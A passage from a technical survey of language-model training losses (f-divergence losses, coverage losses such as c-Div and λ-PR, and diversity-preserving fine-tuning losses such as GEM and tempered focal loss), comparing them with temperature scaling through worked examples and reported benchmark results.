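Roulet, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Loss Functions and Operators Generated by f-Divergences*, put these methods into one framework and tested them at a larger scale. An f-divergence compares two distributions by applying a convex function f to the ratios of their probabilities. Roulet and colleagues convert logits z into the distribution q that maximises

Σ qᵢ zᵢ − Σ f(qᵢ).

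The first sum rewards putting probability on high logits, and the second discourages concentrating it. The function f(u) = u log u, from the KL divergence, gives the softmax and cross-entropy. The function ½(u² − 1), from the chi-square divergence, gives sparsemax, and the α-divergences give entmax. The Jensen–Shannon and squared Hellinger divergences give new losses. In every case the gradient with respect to the logits is q minus the observed outcome, so the population optimum is p as long as generation uses the same function to turn logits into probabilities.

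The slope of f at zero determines whether the output can contain zeros. For u log u, the slope falls to minus infinity, so raising a token's probability slightly above zero always improves the objective. For the chi-square function, the slope is finite, so a token with a low enough logit gets zero probability.

To find the threshold, Roulet and colleagues repeatedly halve the interval that contains it, which avoids sorting and runs well in parallel. In an image classifier, total running time was about the same as with a softmax.

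For pretraining they used a 1.2-billion-parameter transformer and 250 billion tokens of web text, an amount chosen to suit the model's size. They report the share of next tokens that the model predicted correctly:

| Loss | Next-token accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| KL (cross-entropy) | 48.66 |
| α-divergence, α = 1.5 (entmax) | 48.70 |
| Chi-square (sparsemax) | 46.75 |

The gap of 0.04 points between the first two is too small to favour either. Sparsemax was clearly worse, which fits the concern about flat regions, although the experiment does not establish why. Accuracy depends only on the top token, so it cannot show whether entmax removed bad tokens from the tail, which was the purpose of allowing zeros. On ImageNet, a standard image-classification test, entmax led cross-entropy more clearly, 77.56% to 76.87%, while the two new losses scored below 73%.

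The framework also allows a reference distribution, a prior that favours some tokens over others before the model processes the text. Learning this prior during pretraining did not help.

Roulet and colleagues also fine-tuned T5-base, a 250-million-parameter model already pretrained with cross-entropy, on the one-sentence news summaries of XSum. They sampled summaries at temperature 1 and measured ROUGE-2, the overlap of two-word sequences with the reference. Both the chi-square loss and the α = 1.5 loss gave higher scores than cross-entropy.

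They repeated the comparison with distillation, where a small model learns from a larger model's full next-token distribution instead of from single observed tokens. The teacher was an 800-million-parameter T5 and the student was T5-base, both already fine-tuned on XSum. Distillation beat ordinary fine-tuning with every loss, and the same two losses again beat cross-entropy. Distillation supplies a known target distribution, so the two losses' advantage does not depend on how they handle noisy single tokens. However, a summary that overlaps more with one reference may just be a safer summary.

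They also varied the decoding. A model fine-tuned with a sparse loss should use the matching sparse function to turn its logits into probabilities, yet an ordinary softmax gave nearly the same ROUGE-2. This is surprising because softmax gives every token some probability, which adds up over a large vocabulary. In the sparsemax example above, softmax gives the fourth token 5%. If 32,000 tokens shared that token's logit of −1, the other three tokens would get less than 0.1% in total.

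The most likely explanation is that cross-entropy pretraining had already made the logits of implausible tokens very low, and sparse fine-tuning left them low because zeroed tokens get no gradient. If so, the finding would not carry over to a model pretrained with a sparse loss. The finding also differs from that of Martins and colleagues in 2020, whose next-token scores fell noticeably unless they used entmax for both training and sampling. They measured the whole distribution, while ROUGE-2 on short summaries is a much coarser test.

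Roulet and colleagues summarise their results for lay readers as "some improvements on some language model tasks". They did not measure repetition or diversity or use human judges, so their experiments do not show that these losses fix either fault of sampled text. Developers with an existing model can change the fine-tuning loss and keep their generation software, which is the practical attraction of these losses.

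## Losses that raise coverage, and how they compare with raising the temperature

Most replacements for MLE favour likely text at the expense of rare text. Verine and colleagues instead designed losses that push a model to cover more of what people write. Developers who want more variety normally raise the decoding temperature, which needs no training. So a coverage loss is only worth using if it does something that a higher temperature cannot. Verine and colleagues argue that it does, because a higher temperature also makes nonsense more likely.

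### Precision-recall curves

Temperature never changes which texts a softmax model can produce, only how often it produces them. Verine and colleagues therefore study it with the version of precision and recall that compares densities. Sajjadi and colleagues introduced this version in 2018 as a curve, with one point for each value of λ from zero to infinity:

precision(λ) = Σ min(λp, q)

recall(λ) = Σ min(p, q/λ) = precision(λ)/λ

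At λ = ½, a real text counts fully towards recall if the model produces it at least half as often as people do, and partly if less often. At λ = 2, a generated text counts fully towards precision if the model produces it at most twice as often as people do. At λ = 1, both measures equal the overlap of the two distributions, which is 1 minus the total variation distance.

A perfect model's precision-recall curve reaches precision 1 and recall 1 at the same point, which neither of the two faulty models compared earlier can do. *Unifying and extending Precision Recall metrics for assessing generative models* (2024) recommends computing the whole curve, because many evaluations keep only its two end points. *Precision-Recall Divergence Optimization for Generative Modeling with GANs and Normalizing Flows* (2023) shows that each point on the curve corresponds to a different f-divergence, so a developer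 can in principle train a generator for a chosen trade-off between precision and recall.

### Why a higher temperature can lower recall

Models trained with MLE seem to lack some of the variety in their training data. Wu and Farnia (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, compared short continuations sampled from open models with the continuations in the models' training corpora. Their measure, which can be read as the effective number of distinguishable continuations, was 339 for OLMo's training data and 297 for OLMo under unbiased sampling. Pythia and GPT-Neo had similar gaps. The continuations were only two to four tokens long, so the result is little evidence about whole passages.

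A higher temperature flattens the distribution but may not fill such gaps. Verine and colleagues explain why with an example in which the model is wrong at only two positions. In a version with small numbers, the vocabulary has 1,000 tokens, and at each position ten of them are acceptable and equally common in real text.

At the first position, the model gives five of the acceptable tokens a probability of 0.16 each and the other five 0.04 each, where the true value is 0.10. At the second position, it gives each acceptable token 0.098 and spreads the remaining 0.02 over the 990 unacceptable ones.

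| Temperature | Share of the five neglected tokens | Share of acceptable tokens at the second position | Recall at λ = ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 1.00 | 0.62 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.98 | 0.89 |
| 1.3 | 0.26 | 0.87 | 0.95 |
| 1.5 | 0.28 | 0.74 | 0.92 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.41 | 0.78 |

The third column is also the model's precision at high λ. Raising the temperature helps at the first position but hurts at the second. At a temperature of 1, an unacceptable token is about 4,900 times less likely than an acceptable one. At 1.5 it is only about 290 times less likely, and there are 990 unacceptable tokens. Recall rises a little at first, then falls as nonsense takes probability away from all real text.

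Real passages probably contain many positions of the second kind. With ten of them, recall at λ = ½ is 0.83 at temperature 1 and falls to 0.52 at 1.3, so the initial gain disappears.

Verine and colleagues prove that recall follows this rise and fall whenever the share of nonsense is below a threshold, which is 98% in the example. They also give a general upper limit on precision, which for a single position is (K/V) · exp(Z/t), where K is the number of acceptable tokens, V the vocabulary size, Z the largest gap between two logits and t the temperature. At the second position above, the limit exceeds 1 for any temperature below about 1.8, so it doesn't constrain precision there. At the temperatures people use, the argument therefore rests mostly on the two-position example.

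The argument also depends on how few tokens are acceptable in practice. Verine and colleagues estimated this from a strong pretrained model by counting the tokens that hold a given share of its probability at the most open position of each text. For competition programming, 0.03% of the vocabulary held 90% of the probability and 8% held 99%, while for stories the figures were 3.9% and 25%. Some of those tokens are the pretrained model's own errors, so the true figures are probably lower, but stories are still much less constrained than code.

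In *Control the Temperature*, Troshin, Mohammed and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in mathematical reasoning. The accuracy lost at high temperatures came from wrong tokens at sensitive positions. They trained a small classifier to recognise these positions and switched to greedy decoding there, which improved the trade-off between quality and diversity without changing the model's loss.

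In *The Well-Tempered Classifier*, Mattei and Loureiro (2026) show that raising the temperature always raises the entropy of a single next-token distribution, but can lower the entropy of a text generated token by token. In their two-token model, the first token is A with probability 0.51 and B with probability 0.49. After A the second token is almost a coin flip, and after B it is nearly certain. A low temperature makes A more common, so more texts include the coin flip. Raising the temperature from 0.1 to 0.5 lowers the entropy of the two-token text from 1.077 to 1.053. The effect is small, and they leave open whether it matters in real models.

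### Cases where a higher temperature helps

Some models still work well at high temperatures. In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) raised the temperature of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on HumanEval+ programming problems. The chance that at least one of 100 attempts was correct rose from 85.1% at a temperature of 0.8 to 91.0% at 2.6, then dropped steeply near 3. Their standard sampling also uses top-p at 0.95, which may be why the model still worked at such high temperatures. Fine-tuning the model on varied solutions of its own raised the chance to 96.0%, but the confidence intervals overlapped. The fine-tuned model's correct programs differed more from one another in structure.

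Some other models break down much sooner. In *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026), raising the temperature by 0.5 cut the share of valid answers by 87 percentage points for OLMo and 91 for gpt-oss-20b, but did not change it for Qwen3-1.7B. *Evaluating Multiple LLM Generations with Validated Task Coverage* (2026) reports that a higher temperature can improve the coverage of a set of answers while making a single answer worse. Whether it improves coverage depends on how much probability the model gives to tokens that would ruin the text.

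### Reversing truncation, GOLD and TaiLr

Verine and colleagues read loss truncation, GOLD and TaiLr as three ways of favouring precision over recall, and built a reversed version of each.

TruncR keeps the texts that loss truncation would discard first. Its loss for a text x is

−log q(x) if q(x) ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise,

where the algorithm adjusts the threshold δ so that training always skips the share c of the data that the model finds most likely. The optimum caps the probability of the commonest texts and scales up all the others by the same factor. If the three tokens of the shared example were whole texts and c were 0.25, training would skip 0.25 of the 0.6 and learn (0.35, 0.30, 0.10)/0.75, or about (0.47, 0.40, 0.13).

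Verine and colleagues prove that TruncR reaches a recall of at least 1 − c at the point on the curve where precision is 1 − c. This guarantee is weak, since a model that matches p exactly has a recall of 1 at that point.

c-Div generalises GOLD by giving each observed token the weight

q^(1−α).

The order α is 1 for MLE and ½ for the square-root form of GOLD. When α is above 1, a token's weight grows as the model's probability for it falls. With α = 1.4, the weight is 1.2 at a probability of 0.6, 16 at 0.001 and 251 at one in a million.

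The third loss, λ-PR, extends TaiLr to a chosen point on the precision-recall curve with λ ≤ 1. For the token at position l in a text of L tokens, the weight is

λ^((l−1)/L) · q/(γ + (1 − γ)q) if q ≤ δ, and 0 otherwise,

with δ = γλ^(1/L) / (1 − (1 − γ)λ^(1/L)). At λ = 1 the threshold δ is 1 and the loss is TaiLr. Below 1, the first factor falls from 1 at the first token to about λ at the last, so at λ = 0.1 the end of a text counts only about a tenth as much as its beginning. The threshold removes some tokens from training altogether.

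The threshold comes from the definition of recall. At λ = 0.1, a text counts fully if the model gives it at least a tenth of its true probability. A 500-token text meets this condition if the model gives each token at least 99.5% of its true probability. The true probability is unknown, so the method substitutes TaiLr's proxy, γ + (1 − γ)q, where q is the model's probability for the token. With γ = 0.00001, the condition becomes q ≥ 0.002, so training ignores every observed token to which the model already gives more than 0.2%.

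With such a threshold, λ-PR does not determine a single distribution. In the shared example, (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) have equal loss because every token's probability is above 0.002. The loss only pushes each token that ever occurs after a prefix up to at least that probability. How the remaining probability is distributed depends on the initial model, so starting from an MLE-trained model matters. The loss also pushes a typing error that follows a prefix once in a million times towards 0.002.

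| Loss | Settings | Optimum for p = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Loss truncation | c = 0.25 | (0.80, 0.20, 0) |
| TruncR | c = 0.25 | (0.47, 0.40, 0.13) |
| GOLD, square-root form | – | (0.78, 0.20, 0.02) |
| c-Div | α = 1.4 | (0.53, 0.32, 0.15) |
| TaiLr | γ = 0.00001 | (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) |
| λ-PR | λ = 0.1, γ = 0.00001, 500 tokens | any with every real token above 0.002 |

The pseudocode in the paper's appendix uses the weights of GOLD and TaiLr in place of those of c-Div and λ-PR, so anyone who reimplements c-Div or λ-PR should use the formulas above.

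### c-Div and temperature 1.4

The optimum of c-Div follows from the condition that p · w(q)/q is the same for every token. With w = q^(1−α), this means that p/q^α is constant, so

q ∝ p^(1/α).

With a perfectly fitted model, training with c-Div gives the same distribution as training with MLE and sampling at temperature α. For example, if the data distribution is (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and α = 1.4, both give (0.53, 0.32, 0.15). Verine and colleagues start from the α-divergence, which would give q = p if p were known. They replace p with the observed token, as TaiLr does, and this drops a factor of p^(α−1) and moves the optimum. In this ideal case, c-Div has no advantage over MLE at a higher temperature, and its overlap with the data in the example is 0.93, compared with 1 for MLE at temperature 1.

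Any advantage must come from imperfect fitting, and the two-position example shows how it could arise. A temperature of 1.4 raises the probability of nonsense at the second position from 2% to 19%. The target of c-Div gives impossible tokens a probability of zero, because zero raised to any positive power is zero. If a model trained with c-Div also had 2% nonsense, it would get the flatter distribution over real tokens with 2% nonsense instead of 19%.

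This argument holds only if the nonsense comes from the model and not from the data. Suppose 10,000 junk tokens together make up 10% of the real continuations after some prefix, each with a probability of 0.00001. The optimum of c-Div at α = 1.4 puts 69% of the probability on them, and so does temperature 1.4 applied to a perfect MLE fit.

The trained model must also produce about as little nonsense as one trained with MLE, which is doubtful because the loss weights are so large. When a token with a probability of one in a million occurs once, the gradient on its logit is about 250 times as large as under MLE. Because networks treat similar prefixes alike, this update may also make the token more likely after prefixes where it does not belong.

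Klypa and Cherednichenko (2026), in *Diversity in Large Language Models under Supervised Fine-Tuning*, argue more generally, about another loss that has the same optimum as temperature scaling, that fine-tuning stops long before the optimum, so the resulting model differs from an MLE model at the matching temperature. This explains why the two models could differ, but not why the one trained with the new loss should be better.

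### Integer multiplication

Verine and colleagues first tested the losses on a task where they could compute precision and recall exactly. A small transformer learned to write a pair of two-digit numbers and their product modulo 97. Precision was the share of outputs that were well formed and correct, and recall depended on how many different correct pairs the model produced. To imitate a model that neglects some valid tokens, they made half of the possible first digits rarer in the training data than in the uniform reference distribution.

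With MLE, raising the temperature first raised recall but eventually reduced it to zero, as in the two-position example. At temperature 1, truncation, GOLD and TaiLr raised precision, while the reversed losses raised recall. Across temperatures from 0.1 to 5, models trained with higher orders of c-Div had better precision at any given recall than models trained with lower orders.

These results confirm the mechanism under favourable conditions. The training data contained no wrong products for c-Div to amplify. The reference was also flatter than the training data, so the setup ensured that a loss that flattens the distribution would move the model towards the right answer. If the neglected digits make up 20% of the training data and 50% of the reference, the optimum of c-Div at α = 1.4 gives them 27%.

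### MathQA-Python

Verine and colleagues next tested models on writing short Python programs that solve mathematics problems. They measured precision as pass@1, the chance that one attempt is correct, and recall as pass@100 minus pass@1, where pass@100 is the chance that at least one of 100 attempts is correct. The last column below adds the two, which gives pass@100. Llama-Alpaca is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 model that they had first tuned on instructions. They sampled from it at a temperature of 0.5 because its outputs sometimes degenerated at 1.

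| Model and loss | pass@1 (%) | Recall (points) | pass@100 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B, MLE | 42.0 | 36.6 | 78.6 |
| OLMo-1B, TruncR | 29.8 | 43.3 | 73.1 |
| OLMo-1B, c-Div | 30.1 | 46.1 | 76.2 |
| OLMo-1B, λ-PR | 6.4 | 48.1 | 54.5 |
| Llama-Alpaca, MLE | 8.8 | 39.0 | 47.8 |
| Llama-Alpaca, c-Div | 8.2 | 43.4 | 51.6 |
| Llama-Alpaca, λ-PR | 8.3 | 42.1 | 50.4 |

Every reversed loss raised recall by this definition. But for OLMo-1B, the whole gain came from the drop in pass@1, and models trained with any of the three losses solved fewer problems in 100 attempts than the MLE model did. For Llama-Alpaca, the gain came from a higher pass@100, up 3.8 points with c-Div, and pass@1 hardly fell.

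Verine and colleagues also compared models at matched precision. The MLE-trained OLMo reached its highest recall, 47 points, at a temperature of 1.6, where its pass@1 was 20%. c-Div at temperature 1 reached a recall of 50 points with a pass@1 of 21%. That supports the claim that c-Div adds variety with less loss of precision than raising the temperature does, although the same paper elsewhere gives c-Div a pass@1 of 30.1% and a recall of 46.1 points at this setting. With 100 attempts, however, MLE at temperature 1 solves more problems than either. For Llama-Alpaca, c-Div had a slightly higher pass@1 than MLE (8.7% against 6.7%) at the same recall of 49 points. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (2026) finds that a single temperature tuned to the number of attempts usually comes close to the best possible mixture of temperatures, so a tuned MLE model is a strong baseline for this kind of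 test.

### Stories

WritingPrompts has no correct answers, so Verine and colleagues used the method of Le Bronnec and colleagues, which compares vectors of 2,000 generated stories with vectors of 2,000 human stories. All the OLMo-1B stories come from unbiased sampling.

| Loss | Precision (%) | Recall (%) | MAUVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLE | 81.4 | 8.9 | 0.104 |
| Loss truncation, c = 0.25 | 85.5 | 8.9 | 0.074 |
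| TruncR, c = 0.25 | 85.5 | 9.3 | 0.073 |
| GOLD, square-root form | 99.3 | 0.2 | 0.005 |
| c-Div, α = 1.4 | 54.2 | 11.9 | 0.068 |
| TaiLr, γ = 0.00001 | 83.9 | 9.3 | 0.087 |
| λ-PR, λ = 0.1, γ = 0.00001 | 81.3 | 12.6 | 0.096 |

λ-PR did best, with 3.7 points more recall than MLE at practically the same precision. That is about 74 more of the 2,000 human stories falling within the range of the model's output. c-Div gained 3.0 points of recall and lost 27 points of precision, so in this case it did not escape the cost of flattening. TruncR raised precision more than recall, against the theory. MLE had the highest MAUVE score of all, though every score is so low that the differences may mean little.

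Verine and colleagues' comparison of decoding methods, which used the same model and evaluation, gives a rough guide to the noise in these figures. Unbiased sampling scored 84.8 for precision and 8.6 for recall in that comparison. Differences of three or four points in precision are therefore hard to interpret, but λ-PR's gain in recall is larger than the variation seen in recall. Top-p sampling cut recall to 5.8 at p = 0.9 and to 3.3 at p = 0.8, so truncated sampling reduces coverage.

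The larger models gained much more recall with λ-PR but lost precision. For a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, recall rose from 8.1 to 19.0 and precision fell from 77.4 to 59.9. For Llama-Alpaca, again sampled at a temperature of 0.5, recall rose from 4.4 to 26.9 and precision fell from 83.3 to 57.1. A drop in precision that large probably makes the stories visibly worse. In Klypa and Cherednichenko's fine-tuning tests, λ-PR produced the most varied text, but the text was too poor to use.

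Verine and colleagues argue that precision is easier to recover than recall. Lowering the temperature quickly removes low-probability nonsense, as the first row of the two-position table shows, whereas raising it does not reliably recover text the model misses. They therefore recommend training for recall and then lowering the temperature. Temperature sweeps on OLMo-1B from 0.1 to 1.8 support this. Above temperature 1, the MLE model's recall barely improved before it declined, while the models trained for coverage reached higher recall at the same precision.

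Raising the temperature also gave little or no gain in recall in a separate sweep on competition programming with Llama 3.1 models of 8 and 70 billion parameters. That sweep did not test the new losses, so it supports only the diagnosis.

Verine and colleagues acknowledge that their losses can be less stable than MLE. All of their fine-tuning runs on these tasks used MLE for the first of three epochs before switching, and λ-PR needed different settings for different models, with λ between 0.1 and 0.9 and γ between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁵. A likely cause of c-Div's instability is that its weight rises steeply for improbable tokens, so a single scraping error can dominate a batch of ordinary text.

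## Keeping outputs varied in supervised fine-tuning: GEM, focal and tempered focal loss

MixCE and TaiLr address the complaint that MLE spreads probability too widely. Researchers who fine-tune models on example prompts and responses often complain of the opposite, that the model keeps giving almost the same answer. When Klypa and Cherednichenko asked a fine-tuned Mistral-12B for a funny joke ten times, four of the jokes were about a chicken going to a séance and three were about scientists who don't trust atoms.

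Variety also matters outside creative writing. Developers often sample many answers and keep the best, which only helps if the answers differ. Reinforcement learning, which usually follows SFT, can only reinforce answers that the model sometimes gives.

### Does fine-tuning narrow a model?

Klypa and Cherednichenko fine-tuned six models of 8 to 14 billion parameters on Alpaca, a set of 52,000 instructions with answers, and had each model write ten endings for each of 100 short stories. For OLMo-2-13B, self-BLEU between the endings rose from 12.3 before fine-tuning to 24.5 after. On short everyday questions, it rose from 13.9 to 45.0. However, the stories' quality score from a language model judge also rose, from 3.7 to 4.8 out of 5, so some of the original variety was probably incoherence.

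*Preserving Diversity in Supervised Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2024) reports a much smaller loss of variety. Self-BLEU between answers from Llama-3.1-8B rose from 26.4 to 28.9 after fine-tuning. The base model's prompt included five worked examples, which probably narrowed its answers too.

The same thing happens in mathematics. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) reports that the longer Gemma-2-2B trained, the more its 100 solutions to each school problem converged on a single line of reasoning. Models lose variety at different stages of training. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) compares two series of models built from the same base model. The reasoning series kept only 36% of the base model's diversity on school problems after SFT. The other series lost most of its diversity later, when it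 trained on preferences between pairs of answers.

None of this shows that cross-entropy itself favors similar answers. Its population optimum is p, so with enough data it reproduces whatever variety the fine-tuning set contains. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev and Fithian, 2026) measures diversity by the chance that two sampled answers match. Depending on the model and dataset, fine-tuned models were either less or more varied than their target. The gap shrank as the data grew, so small samples are one cause of the mismatch. Variety may also fall because the fine-tuning answers are less varied than the base model's, in which case a loss that keeps more variety deliberately departs from the data.

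### GEM: a game between two distributions

Cross-entropy also lowers the probability of good alternatives to the observed token, as with "happy" and "glad" earlier. With only one response per prompt, little in the data raises it again, and the loss keeps lowering it until the observed token has all the probability. Li and colleagues wanted a loss that takes probability mainly from the model's strongest wrong guesses and stops before that point.

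Their method, GEM (game-theoretic entropy maximisation), adds a second distribution, r, that controls which tokens lose. The model's distribution q and the controller r optimise different things:

- r maximises Σ r log q + β H(r), where H is entropy;
- q minimises −log q(observed token) + Σ r log q, treating r as fixed.

The controller's problem has an exact solution, r proportional to q^(1/β), which is the model's own distribution at temperature β. GEM therefore needs no second network and takes about as much compute as MLE. Its gradient raises the observed token's logit in proportion to 1 − r and lowers every other token's logit in proportion to r, where MLE would use q.

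With β = 0.7, GEM's controller is about (0.69, 0.26, 0.05) for a model that predicts q = (0.6, 0.3, 0.1). If the first token occurs, MLE raises its logit by 0.40 and lowers the others by 0.30 and 0.10. GEM raises it by 0.31 and lowers the others by 0.26 and 0.05. At β = 1, GEM is the same as MLE. As β approaches 0, GEM lowers only the logit of the most likely token, and the updates stop once the observed token is the most likely.

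The game is at rest when r = p, which means that

q ∝ p^β.

For the shared example and β = 0.7, this gives (0.53, 0.32, 0.15). Li and colleagues prove that the same distribution minimises reverse KL with an extra reward for entropy, weighted by 1/β − 1, which is 0.43 here. The extra reward raises the weight on the entropy part of reverse KL from 1 to 1.43 and so flattens the distribution, whereas MixCE drops that part and sharpens it.

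### Why an entropy bonus lifts nonsense

A more obvious remedy is to keep cross-entropy and subtract ω H(q) from the loss, where ω sets the strength of the bonus. At the optimum of that loss, every token that never follows the prefix still gets a probability of

exp(−1/ω − H(q)).

This is tiny for any one token, but a vocabulary may contain 128,000 tokens. In the shared example, nonsense tokens would together receive about 0.3% of the probability at ω = 0.06, 7% at ω = 0.08 and 19% at ω = 0.1, so a small increase in ω takes the bonus from having almost no effect to being far too strong.

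Experiments show the same abrupt change. In *Learning While Staying Curious*, Wang, Gu and colleagues (2026) found that small weights barely raised entropy, while weights of 0.08 or more could push some predictions towards uniform and destabilise training. At 0.06, training was stable but accuracy did not reliably improve. Li and colleagues used a weight of 0.1, and their model's answer about Atlantis contained stray fragments such as "éhoFLICT" mid-sentence.

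An entropy bonus can raise the probability of unlikely tokens. Li and colleagues attribute this to a gradient that grows without limit as a token's probability approaches zero. Klypa and Cherednichenko correctly reply that the gradient on the logit, which training actually uses, shrinks to zero. But cross-entropy's downward push on an unlikely token shrinks too, and the entropy bonus outweighs it whenever the token's probability is below the value in the formula above.

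GEM never raises the logit of a token that does not occur, because r is always positive, but it hardly lowers that logit either. In the earlier example, where 990 unacceptable tokens share 2% of the probability, the total downward push on them is 0.02 under MLE and about 0.0005 under GEM with β = 0.7. GEM therefore relies on pretraining to have already made most unacceptable tokens unlikely.

### GEM as cross-entropy at a different temperature

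Klypa and Cherednichenko prove that GEM has exactly the same gradient as a rescaled cross-entropy,

−β log r(observed token).

The proof requires only the logit gradients. The first part of GEM's loss contributes q minus the observed outcome, and the second contributes r − q. The q terms cancel, leaving r minus the observed outcome, which is also the gradient of the rescaled loss. Li and colleagues used a slightly modified loss in their experiments, but they set it to be almost linear, so the result should nearly hold for their models too.

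GEM thus amounts to training with MLE on logits divided by 0.7, then generating text without the division. If the fit is perfect, this gives the same distribution as sampling from an ordinary MLE model at a temperature of 1/0.7, or about 1.43. That distribution is also the optimum of c-Div at α = 1.43.

Fine-tuning is too short to reach that optimum, so the result depends on the starting point. Raising the temperature after MLE flattens every prediction, including those that fine-tuning barely changed. GEM starts from the pretrained model at temperature 1 and flattens a prediction only as far as training moves it. In the example with 2% nonsense, a temperature of 1.43 raises the nonsense to 21%, while a GEM model whose logits have not moved at that position stays at 2%. This is a good reason to expect the two methods to differ, but only a comparison with an MLE model sampled at a higher temperature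 can show whether GEM is better in practice. A model trained with GEM from scratch would have no sensible starting distribution to preserve.

### GEM's own experiments

Li and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B for three epochs on UltraFeedback, a set of about 61,000 prompts and responses, with β = 0.7. The average entropy of next-token predictions was 0.76 under GEM and 0.42 under MLE. Single answers were about equally good, but GEM did better when the model had many attempts:

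| Test | MLE | GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Chat win rate against GPT-4, one answer (%) | 24.5 | 24.9 |
| Chat win rate against GPT-4, best of 32 (%) | 47.3 | 50.4 |
| HumanEval programming, one attempt (%) | 32.7 | 32.6 |
| HumanEval programming, any of 100 attempts (%) | 75.5 | 82.5 |
| GSM8K school mathematics, any of 16 attempts (%) | 88.8 | 91.1 |

The chat scores come from a reward model, a network that rates answers, and the same model seems to have both picked the best answer and computed the win rate. The programming result is more reliable because running the code shows whether it works.

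Every model was sampled at a temperature of 0.6. By the equivalence above, a fully trained GEM model at 0.6 behaves like an MLE model at about 0.86, so raising the MLE model's temperature may achieve some of the gain. Fithian and colleagues' results with Qwen3 also suggest this.

GEM's best-of-32 win rate rose steadily from 47.5% at β = 1 to 50.4% at β = 0.7, then slipped to 50.1% at 0.6. MLE, which is essentially GEM with β = 1, scored 47.3%, so the 2.9-point gain at β = 0.7 is well above the 0.2-point difference between those two runs. The model also forgot less of its pretraining with GEM. Its average accuracy on six general benchmarks fell by 0.3 points after GEM and 1.5 after MLE, and its parameters stayed closer to their starting values with GEM.

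### Focal loss

Focal loss takes another route to flatter predictions, by paying less attention to tokens that the model already predicts well. Lin and colleagues introduced it in 2017 for detecting objects in images. For an observed token with probability q, it is

−(1 − q)^κ log q,

and κ = 0 gives MLE. Its gradient is the MLE gradient multiplied by the token weight

g(q) = (1 − q)^κ − κ q (1 − q)^(κ−1) log q.

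At κ = 3, focal loss gives a token a weight g of 0.004 at a probability of 0.9, 0.21 at 0.6, 1.29 at 0.1 and 1.02 at 0.001. The weight never exceeds 1.3, so a single improbable token cannot dominate a batch, whereas with c-Div it can.

Focal loss is not proper, because with more than two outcomes a local loss can be proper only if it is logarithmic. For the shared example, the optimum condition p g(q)/q = constant gives q = (0.53, 0.34, 0.13) at κ = 1 and q = (0.46, 0.35, 0.19) at κ = 3. In *On Focal Loss for Class-Posterior Probability Estimation*, Charoenphakdee, Vongkulbhisal and colleagues (2020) prove that q ranks the outcomes in the same order as p and that a fixed formula recovers p from q.

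They also prove that focal loss does not always flatten the distribution. It lowers the top probability whenever the model's top prediction is above 0.5, but raises it when that prediction is low enough. For κ = 3, I calculate that focal loss always flattens when the top prediction is above about 0.25 and always sharpens when it is below about 0.09.

 

At those settings, the loss flattens the predicted distribution when one next word is clearly the most likely, as in a stock phrase, and slightly sharpens it when many words are plausible, as at the start of a story.

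### Tempered focal loss

Klypa and Cherednichenko blame the loss of variety on two things: the model neglects rare patterns in the fine-tuning data, and it forgets what it learned in pretraining. They expected focal loss to help with the neglect and GEM with the forgetting, so they combined the two. Tempered focal loss (TOFU) is

−g(q) · β log r(observed token),

where r is again the model's distribution at temperature β, and training treats g(q) as fixed. They compute g from q because r makes small probabilities smaller still, which would distort the weights.

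The values κ = 3 and β = 0.8 were chosen by testing Mistral-12B, mainly on a set of science questions, and were kept for every other model. With these values, the optimum for the shared example is about (0.45, 0.35, 0.20), flatter than GEM's (0.53, 0.32, 0.15).

### The six-model comparison

Klypa and Cherednichenko compared the losses on Mistral-12B, OLMo-2-13B, Pythia-12B, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-8B and Phi-4-14B. To save memory, they compressed the models to 4 bits and trained small add-on matrices for one epoch. They sampled ten answers per prompt at temperature 1 with top-p at 0.9. NoveltyBench, a set of 100 prompts with many good answers, uses a classifier to count how many of the ten are really different. The results for OLMo-2-13B are typical:

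| Loss | Stories: self-BLEU | Stories: quality (0–5) | Short questions: self-BLEU | Short questions: quality (0–5) | NoveltyBench: distinct answers of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 12.3 | 3.7 | 13.9 | 3.8 | – |
| MLE | 24.5 | 4.8 | 45.0 | 4.3 | 6.5 |
| Focal | 15.9 | 4.7 | 29.0 | 4.2 | 7.7 |
| GEM | 13.2 | 4.6 | 27.0 | 4.1 | 8.1 |
| TOFU | 11.9 | 4.6 | 21.3 | 4.1 | 8.3 |
| λ-PR | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.3 | 9.4 |

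λ-PR, the coverage loss of Verine and colleagues, shows why self-BLEU needs a quality score beside it. Among the other losses, TOFU had the lowest self-BLEU on stories and short questions for all six models, at a cost in quality of 0.1 to 0.3 points against MLE. The ranking held when answers could run to 512 tokens and when the fine-tuning data came from UltraFeedback. On NoveltyBench, the average over the six models was 6.6 distinct answers under MLE, 7.6 under focal loss, 8.0 under GEM and 8.2 under TOFU.

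The added variety did not always make the outputs better. After TOFU training, Mistral-12B's jokes were nearly all different, but one explained that firefighters fight because they have nine lives. The comparison also lacks human answers as a reference, so we can't tell from it how low self-BLEU should be. OLMo's stories after TOFU training were already more varied than the base model's.

The paper presents the success of GEM and focal loss as support for its two explanations. But any loss that flattens predictions would lower self-BLEU, so the results do little to explain why variety was lost. The comparison lacks the natural control, an MLE model sampled at a higher temperature.

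Accuracy on factual multiple-choice questions barely changed under focal loss, GEM or TOFU, while safety changed a little more. On one set of harmful requests, the share that Qwen-3-8B failed to refuse rose from 54.4% under MLE to 61.9% under GEM and 56.8% under TOFU. Phi-4 showed a similar pattern. On another set of harmful requests, however, the differences were smaller and went in both directions.

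### Mathematics and later reinforcement learning

Klypa and Cherednichenko also fine-tuned three mathematics models on 100,000 worked problems. They measured coverage, the chance that at least one of 16 attempts is correct, and the average success of a single attempt. The table averages the three models:

| Benchmark | MLE: coverage (single) | GEM: coverage (single) | TOFU: coverage (single) |
|---|---|---|---|
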